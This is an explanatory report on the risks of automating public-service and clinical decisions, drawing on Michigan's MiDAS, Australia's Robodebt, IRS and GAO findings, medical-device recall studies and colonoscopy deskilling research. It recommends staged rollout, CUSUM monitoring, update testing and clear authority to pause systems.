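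People then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent them a demand for repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If they did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Many people missed the messages because they had moved house or stopped claiming. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the following May. She did not reply, and a year later the agency ordered her to repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. A member of staff had opened her case, so it was not fully automatic, but staff and the computer applied the same rules.

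Reports often put the error rate at 93%. That figure covers only the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The final results are in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed 85% of these. Investigators had been involved in the other 22,589, and it reversed 44%. Together, that makes:

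0.85 × 40,195 + 0.44 × 22,589 ≈ 44,100 reversals

In most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They may still have owed the overpayment, but not the penalty.

The 44% shows that adding a person to the process did not make it reliable. Staff could use the same rules as the computer, and a reviewer who has to treat silence as fraud will repeat the computer's mistake. The gap between 44% and 85% does not measure how much investigators helped, because they may have received the more suspicious cases.

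The small number of appeals did not show that the findings were accurate either. Only 4,955 fraud findings from this period, about 7% of the total, were resolved on appeal. That is about 225 a month over 22 months, while the agency was making about 2,000 findings a month that it would later reverse.

### The staff who had already gone

Michigan had cut its unemployment staff a year before MiDAS started. WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012) reports that the state planned to lay off about 400 of its 1,200 unemployment insurance workers. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) attributes the cuts to the economic recovery, which had reduced both claims and federal funding, though people sometimes blame MiDAS. When the agency began accusing people automatically, it had a third fewer staff to answer their questions.

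Some people inside and outside the agency had recommended a safer design. CSG, a consulting company, advised that the computer should only suggest a decision and that an examiner should review it. One weakness of this advice was that an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also suggested telling people clearly that they had to answer the questionnaire, but the agency's new form did not warn them that failing to answer would count as fraud.

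Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". In a 2021 opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not establish which director had received the advice. The director who took over in April 2014 said she knew of no problems beyond an occasional "hiccup". She switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

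Correcting the errors took much longer. The agency finished its review two years after the system was switched off and began refunding $20.8 million. Eighteen months later, it was still looking for roughly 500 people it owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

The courts have not treated everyone's case as equally strong. In a 2023 appeal, published by FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from a claim by the four remaining plaintiffs. The agency had sent each plaintiff notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money. The judges did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

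### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments, was also rule-based automation, not modern AI. The inquiry described "a system of business rules" that could not depart from a fixed set of actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

The scheme relied on income averaging, which divides a person's annual income from tax records evenly across every fortnight of the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed benefits. The government then tells her that she owes money, although she reported her income correctly.

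The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. The scheme began as a pilot in April 2015 and then expanded. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that officials wanted to pursue as many debts in a week as the department usually did in a year. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

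According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes through private debt collectors. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging.

The harm went beyond money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

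The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019 and decided the next year to cancel the debts. People who had joined a class action received about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that a court approved another A$475 million in June 2026.

### Would more practice have helped?

In the learning-curve formula, practice removes only the part of the error rate above e∞, the level at which errors settle. Robodebt's e∞ was high because its method, income averaging, was wrong. Staff with ten years' experience of averaging would have worked faster than beginners but produced the same unlawful debts.

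The government also continued Robodebt for almost three years after the end of 2016, even though tribunals repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging and the scheme was already facing heavy public criticism. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commissioner's preface, which describes a rushed introduction, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that it was not. The headnote of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) also refers to ministers and public servants who failed to establish that the scheme was unlawful. Robodebt had a pilot too, but a pilot does not protect people if the organisers never ask whether the method is lawful.

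Inexperience explains slightly more of what happened in Michigan. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing data that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. Engineers could have found and fixed that fault. Staff did learn that the results were wrong, though it took them 22 months. But the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud would have kept producing false findings however skilled the staff became.

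A short local test would have exposed the problem. If experienced examiners had investigated 20 of the computer's findings before the agency sent any out, they would probably have rejected about 17, judging by the later reversal rate. This assumes that the examiners were free to ignore the rules and ask people what had happened.

Both governments underestimated the effort of using automation safely in one respect, by leaving out the slow and expensive work of investigating each case. The Department of Labor told Michigan that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance for the person to respond. Part of the saving therefore came from skipping work that the law required. Any agency that expects a large saving should find out which steps the new process omits and why the old process included them.

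A modern language model could read a person's written explanation, which MiDAS could not use, and might ask a sensible follow-up question. But its errors would be harder to undo. Once a court rejects a fixed rule, an agency can find every case decided under it and cancel those decisions together, as Australia did with averaging. If an AI system makes scattered mistakes for different reasons, experienced staff have to reopen the cases one by one.

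### The US tax service plans more AI with fewer specialists

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, had 10 listed uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 by June 2025. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what had happened to the people who supported them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reports heavy losses in the first half of 2025:

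| Part of the IRS | What it lost |
|---|---|
| Research and analytics unit | 63 people who worked on AI at least part of the time, about 10% of the unit |
| AI governance team | More than three-quarters of its staff |
| Chief technology officer's AI team | About half its staff, after which it paused or dropped support for 10 of 11 projects |
| Procurement office | More than 40% of its staff |

Meanwhile, the IRS planned to use more AI. In August 2025 its parent department, the Treasury, told all Treasury IT organisations to start using approved AI tools immediately. The IRS had not worked out which skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost. Because of a hiring freeze, it was relying on training its remaining staff. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to write an AI workforce plan.

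The loss of procurement staff may matter more than it seems, because about 80% of the AI projects involved contractors. Officials who had to justify their contracts to the Treasury struggled to answer some questions because the people who knew the technical details had left.

Losing other staff can also make an AI system useless or less accurate. One IRS model selects tax returns for audit, but the agency may not deploy it because it may have nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also mean fewer known outcomes to train the next model on, so if an agency cuts its auditors because AI can select cases, the AI may select them poorly a few years later.

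GAO did not find that these losses had already harmed taxpayers. The job cuts were part of a wider reduction in the federal workforce, not a decision to replace people with AI. In most of the fraud and compliance projects, an official still decides whether to act on the AI's output. The evidence so far shows a higher risk, which the IRS could reduce by starting fewer projects.

People who leave also take institutional memory with them, the knowledge of how a system developed and why it works as it does. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that AI can hide this loss. Managers see plausible output and conclude that the software has replaced the staff's abilities, then discover otherwise when something unusual goes wrong. The paper offers no new data, but the IRS fits its description in one way. A count of its AI projects would show growth while the people who understood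 them were leaving. Knowledge is lost at once when someone resigns, whereas deskilling, in which staff lose abilities they no longer practise, is slower.

AI may also help preserve such knowledge. The IRS is developing tools that read old program code, explain what it does and draft a modern replacement. One of its main databases uses a 60-year-old programming language that few people know. It would make sense to finish that work and have the remaining experts check the explanations before they leave.

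### Agencies do not write down what they learn

A second audit found that four federal agencies were also not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. The audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), examined 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Officials said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

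The Department of Veterans Affairs had paid for a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials dropped it in January 2023, before it went live, because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. That was a good decision, but nobody recorded the reasons, even though the department was buying other AI tools for suicide prevention.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used AI to assess storm and flood damage from aerial photographs. Its staff noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of home, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem. The agency then renewed the contract for 12 months, so colleagues responding to a disaster elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. By February 2026 the agency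 had stopped using the model.

All four agencies agreed to change their policies. A useful record can be short, but it needs to give the error rate staff found, the cases the system handled badly, the hours the work took compared with the forecast, and any contract terms that caused trouble. Abandoned projects need this record as much as successful ones do.

### What to do before removing posts

The Swedish breast-screening trial is a good example of a public service that measured results before relying on a new process. The old route stayed open for half of the women, so the researchers could check whether the cut in radiologists' reading work led to more missed cancers. A benefits agency rarely has a research team of that kind, but it can copy the order of the steps:

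1. Get written legal advice on the whole process, including what happens to people who do not reply.
2. Run the system in shadow mode alongside the old process, and compare its answers with experienced staff's decisions on a random sample of cases.
3. Extend it in stages, and never beyond the number of decisions at which the appeals queue starts to grow.
4. Move staff whose work the system has reduced to appeals and checking.
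5. Remove posts only after errors and appeals have stayed within limits that the agency set before launch.
6. Record what happened, including what departing staff know about unusual cases.

The fourth step is to add appeals capacity. In the invented agency, extending the system to every case produces 400 appeals a month, four times what the staff can hear. Even if the agency halves the error rate, it still needs to double its appeals capacity. The people who used to make the decisions are the obvious ones to hear the extra appeals.

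For the fifth step, the agency needs an error rate from a random audit that includes decisions nobody appealed. Suppose it will accept errors in up to 2% of cases. If experts re-examine 400 random decisions and find no more than three errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. It could require that result in two successive quarters, and require staff to hear appeals within a month. If the share of appeals that succeed rises, the agency should investigate before cutting more staff. It also needs a separate audit of decisions that take money away, because the overall error rate could be low even if the rate among fraud findings is high.

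People also need a way to reach a member of staff, and time to use it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to a review, and no debt collection while someone is disputing the debt unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommended that agencies consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and document the assumptions behind promised savings. In Michigan, staff finally got the automatic decisions switched off. If an agency has already laid off such staff, its automatic decisions may continue until journalists or a court intervene.

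### The cost of running two systems

An agency may not have the money to keep its old process fully staffed until new software is shown to work. In 2012, for example, federal funding for Michigan's staff was falling whether or not the state bought a computer system.

The existing service can also be very poor. Michigan Public (2012) reports that the state's unemployment agency received more than a million calls that August and answered fewer than 10% of them. One examiner who had just lost his job at the agency had to call 15 times to ask about his own claim. People who cannot get through may go without money they are owed, so a slow rollout of a system that pays claims correctly would also harm them. Purchasing adds to the delay. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract can take two years.

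These are good reasons to automate, but they do not justify removing every check at once. The layoffs in Michigan were expected to save about $35 million a year, or roughly $81,000 per job. At that rate, 100 examiners would have cost about $15 million over the 22 months of automatic fraud decisions, less than the $20.8 million the state later set out to refund. Each examiner would have had about 31 fraud cases a month. By this rough estimate, the state could probably have afforded to have examiners review every case before it accused anyone, though they would have needed better rules than the computer's.

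An agency that doesn't have enough staff to check every decision can choose which ones to automate first. A wrongly approved claim loses the agency some money, which it may be able to recover, but a person wrongly accused of fraud may lose wages they need for rent. The agency could therefore let the system approve straightforward claims and leave refusals, penalties and debts to people. It would still need to audit the approvals, because criminals may learn what the system accepts. But claimants would get their money sooner, and staff would have more time for cases where mistakes do the most harm.

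## Watching the system after launch and keeping skills alive

Michigan's unemployment agency took 22 months to switch off its automatic fraud findings. An organisation that keeps the right records can find out much sooner whether its staff are still learning to use a system, have finished learning, or are getting worse. It also needs to know how well they would cope without the system.

### What to record

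| Record | What a rise may mean | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in a random sample of cases | The tool or its users are getting worse | Cases are harder, or reviewers are stricter |
| Overrides, where staff reject the output | The output is getting worse | Staff are better at spotting errors, or trust the tool less |
| Near misses, where someone catches an error in time | The tool or its users are making more errors | Checking has improved |
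| Time per case | Staff are confused or correcting more | Staff are checking more carefully |
| Complaints and appeals | More people are being harmed | More people know how to complain |

Each of these measures can rise for a good reason, so the organisation has to read them together. If sampled errors and time per case both fall and then stay level for several months, staff have probably finished learning. If time per case keeps falling while sampled errors rise, people may have stopped checking. Each entry also needs the date, the type of case, the software version and how many cases the user has handled, or nobody can tell whether a change came from a bad update or a group of new staff.

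Incident reports are useful for finding new kinds of problem, but they miss most of the harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the sampled events that harmed patients. Staff often did not think the event needed reporting. An AI error can be even easier to miss, since a patient whose scan the system wrongly cleared looks the same as a healthy one. A rise in reports may be good news if it means staff have learned to recognise the tool's mistakes.

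### The cumulative sum chart

A monthly error rate can hide a problem that began halfway through the month. Surgical departments often use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead and update it after every case. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954 to detect small changes in a production process, according to *Improving Outcomes Defending Patient Safety*.

The organisation first picks an acceptable error rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. For knee replacements, *The learning curve for minimally invasive Oxford phase 3 unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* used failure rates of 20% and 40%. The score starts at zero and changes with each case:

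new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + W)

W = ln(p₁/p₀) after an error

W = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a correct case

Errors raise the score and correct cases lower it. The score cannot go below zero, so a long run of good work does not hide a later decline.

Suppose a benefits office accepts errors in 5% of cases and considers 15% unacceptable. An error then adds 1.10 and a correct case subtracts 0.11. Multiplying both by nine and rounding gives simpler steps, +10 and −1. The office decides to pause if the score reaches 30. This is an invented run of cases:

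| Cases | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Correct | 0 |
| 8 | Error | 10 |
| 9–20 | Correct | 0 |
| 21 | Error | 10 |
| 22–25 | Correct | 6 |
| 26 | Error | 16 |
| 27–28 | Correct | 14 |
| 29 | Error | 24 |
| 30–32 | Correct | 21 |
| 33 | Error | 31: pause |

The error at case 8 had no lasting effect on the score, but four errors in 13 cases pushed it over the limit. If the office handled 100 cases a month and looked only at monthly figures, it would have processed another 67 cases before anybody noticed.

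The limit is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains. With these steps and a limit of 30, an office whose true error rate is 5% will get a false alarm about every 680 cases on average. If the true rate is 15%, the chart will reach the limit after about 39 cases. Raising the limit to 40 reduces false alarms to about one every 2,100 cases, but detection then takes about 54 cases. Because false alarms can occur at either limit, reaching it is a reason to pause and investigate but does not prove that the system has failed.

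Someone also has to check whether each case on the chart was right. If the office audits one case in ten, it needs about 390 live cases to get 39 audited ones, so it may want to audit a larger share just after launch.

A variant of the chart shows when someone has finished learning. According to *Learning curve for microscopic unilateral laminectomy for bilateral decompression surgery*, it treats the trainee as not yet competent until the score crosses a limit. The ordinary chart is used from then on. In the benefits office, the scoring would be reversed, so that a correct case adds 1 and an error subtracts 10. A new caseworker would need at least 30 correct cases to reach a limit of 30.

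Both charts can be unfair to people who take the hardest cases. *The teaching order of using direct laryngoscopy first*, a trial with trainees learning to insert breathing tubes, adjusted for this by estimating the risk of failure with each patient beforehand. A failure added 1 minus that risk, so failing with a difficult patient, whose risk was 20%, would add 0.80, and with an easy one, whose risk was 2%, 0.98.

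### When the vendor updates the model

An organisation can check an update for new errors by running the old and new versions on a set of past cases with known answers. The set should include a random sample of recent work, rare cases in which a mistake would be serious, and every case the system has got wrong. The vendor should not have the answers, in case it tunes the model to them.

Suppose a hospital keeps 400 such cases:

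| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 348 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 24 | 16 |

An update to a hospital's AI tool might correct 24 errors but introduce 12 new ones, raising accuracy from 90% to 93%. Someone needs to read the 12 cases it now gets wrong. If nine of them involve patients over 80, the hospital could delay the update, stop using the tool for that group, or warn staff before they start using the new version. A 24-to-12 split could also just about be chance, so the hospital should not be too confident that the new version is better.

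If the new version passes, the hospital can run it in shadow mode for a week or two to check that it works with live data. It should then start a new CUSUM chart and audit more cases for a while, as it did after launch.

All this assumes that the vendor announces the update. To catch unannounced updates, the organisation can run the same 50 saved cases every week and compare the answers. Language models can give different answers to the same question even without an update, so the organisation first has to run the cases several times to see how much variation is normal. The contract should also guarantee notice of updates, a visible version number, and the right to delay an update or return to the previous version. These terms are much easier to get before signing.

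### Do AI devices fail early?

Recalls of medical devices suggest that the first year after clearance deserves extra attention. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same main route, which does not require manufacturers to test a device on patients first. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

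The 43% somewhat exaggerates the early risk, because many of the devices were too recent to have had later recalls, and a device with several recalls counts several times. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by also estimating how many devices would get through each period without any recall. By that measure, 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after that. The yearly risk therefore roughly halved after the first year and nearly halved again after the third.

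Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, counting each device once. The median time to recall was 458 days, so an organisation that stops watching closely after 12 months would miss more than half of those recalls. Of the 31 devices with reports of usage problems, 12 had been recalled, compared with under 4% of the rest. These problems include people using the software in ways the manufacturer did not expect, which may indicate poor fit or inexperience as much as a defect.

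Neither study measures how long an organisation takes to learn to use a device, because both count time from FDA clearance. If a hospital buys a product that was cleared three years ago, its staff are still new to it. Recall records also leave out badly chosen thresholds and alerts that staff ignore, and no comparable list exists for the chatbots that law firms use.

Reports of individual incidents are even harder to interpret. A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. During the device's about three years on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the device's maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions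 and adverse events by late 2025. At least ten people were reportedly injured, including two who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. But nobody can tell whether surgery became more dangerous without knowing how many operations used the device. Surgeons may have used it more often, and publicity and lawsuits can prompt more reports. The FDA does not confirm the reports, and sometimes gets several about one incident. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" that the AI had caused any injury.

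People who file reports can also blame the AI wrongly. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed one in only one case, though it did not fully explain the others. A hospital that logs every operation, with the software version and any discrepancy the surgeon notices, can calculate how often discrepancies occur.

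### Do staff lose skills they no longer practise?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

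In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined on days without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. So either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to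 find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, which is somewhat reassuring about the most dangerous growths.

If the deskilling is real, it also affects how buyers should read other trials. The AI seems to raise detection, from 22.4% on days without it to 25.3% on days with it in the same months. But detection in those months was lower than it had been before anyone had AI.

Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after it was removed. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

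| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Their apparent lasting gain after its removal disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors. Three with below-average detection rates did far fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice in the 17 months or so between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. The trial does not rule out a substantial loss among the experienced doctors, whose results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

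The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the tool. Even if it does, doctors would have no time to readjust in a sudden outage.

The third study comes from a single Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) used CUSUM analysis to track three years of colonoscopies (4,712 after matching similar patients). When working without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

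In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), two Oxford doctors, Henry and East, point out that in the same data, doctors found more of the serious lesions without AI. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial ones. In its *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team gives the counts as 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team argues that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation than distraction, because cancers that large are hard to overlook. For high-grade adenomas, the percentages are 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are close, at 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages are probably shares of all the adenomas found, which would lower the AI group's figure because that group had more small ones. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, though the numbers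 are small.

So there is one worrying study with serious confounders and two reassuring ones that could have missed an effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer, so it is also unclear how much the disputed adenomas matter to patients.

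*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people don't learn a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. Trainees face this second risk. A junior lawyer who has always let AI summarise cases may never have learned to do it, whereas experienced doctors can return to a skill they once used.

### Practice and a fallback

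An organisation can protect itself without settling the dispute. European specialists recommend tracking measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after AI is introduced, and considering withdrawing it if it has unwanted effects. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a period without AI might be needed to see what doctors can do alone. These recommendations are expert opinion, because there are few trials to draw on.

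Measuring one person's skill this way is difficult. A hospital needs about 800 unaided colonoscopies before and 800 after to reliably detect a fall in a doctor's rate from 28% to 22%. With only 100 in each period, the rate could move by 12 percentage points by chance. The hospital can instead pool results across a department or test individuals on recorded cases with known answers.

Regular unaided work gives staff practice and the organisation its measurements, but it can also deprive people of the tool's help. If the AI helps as much as it helped Norway's less experienced doctors, doctors who work without it one day in ten would find polyps in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100. Practising on old cases avoids this problem and works well for reading scans or checking legal citations, but it is a poor substitute for handling a colonoscope. None of these studies tested how much practice is enough.

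The organisation also needs enough people to do the work if the system fails. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a programme reduced its staff to match and the AI then stopped, the remaining radiologists would have nearly 80% more reading to do. The programme could postpone some appointments, but an emergency department could not. Managers can run a planned drill, with the system off for a shift and extra staff on hand, to see how many cases people can handle and whether they still know the old procedure. They should use the results to set minimum staffing.

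### Legal duties to monitor

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, which include many that help decide benefit claims, assist judges or form part of medical devices. A private law firm's research tool generally falls outside this category. The organisations must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

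The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Organisations should check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply to them.

US federal agencies have their own rules in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to introduce minimum practices, including testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, staff training and a way for people to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency has to stop using it unless its chief AI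 officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum does not apply to private hospitals. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but they don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. A hospital that records only what the law requires will miss most of its early warnings.

### Who can stop the system

Before launch, the organisation should write down what evidence will trigger a pause and who can order one.

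| Evidence | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A death or serious harm in which the system may have played a part | Whoever is in charge of the shift | Stop using it for similar cases immediately |
| The CUSUM score reaches its limit | The safety lead | Pause it in that team and review the recent errors within two working days |
| An update arrives unannounced or fails the test on saved cases | The IT lead | Return to the old version, or to shadow mode |
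| Nobody can produce the monitoring figures | The safety lead | Pause any expansion, and suspend the system if the figures are still missing a month later |

The people in the middle column need the authority to pause the system without asking the manager who bought it. Restarting it should take longer and require a second person's agreement, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

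Switching off a tool whose error rate has risen can harm more people than leaving it on while engineers look for the fault. For example, the tool's error rate may have doubled from 2% to 4%, but staff working without it may make errors in 6% of cases. The safety lead therefore needs a recent error rate for unaided work, which the drills and practice days can supply. The lead may also be able to suspend the tool only for the cases it handles worst.

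Sunk costs, the money and effort that nobody can recover, often delay the decision to stop using a system. Suppose an agency has spent £2 million on a system that now costs £300,000 a year more to run than it saves. The £2 million is gone whether or not the agency stops, but the managers who approved the purchase may feel that stopping would mean admitting they wasted the money. Someone who had no part in the purchase should therefore review the evidence and compare only the future costs and harms of continuing with those of stopping.
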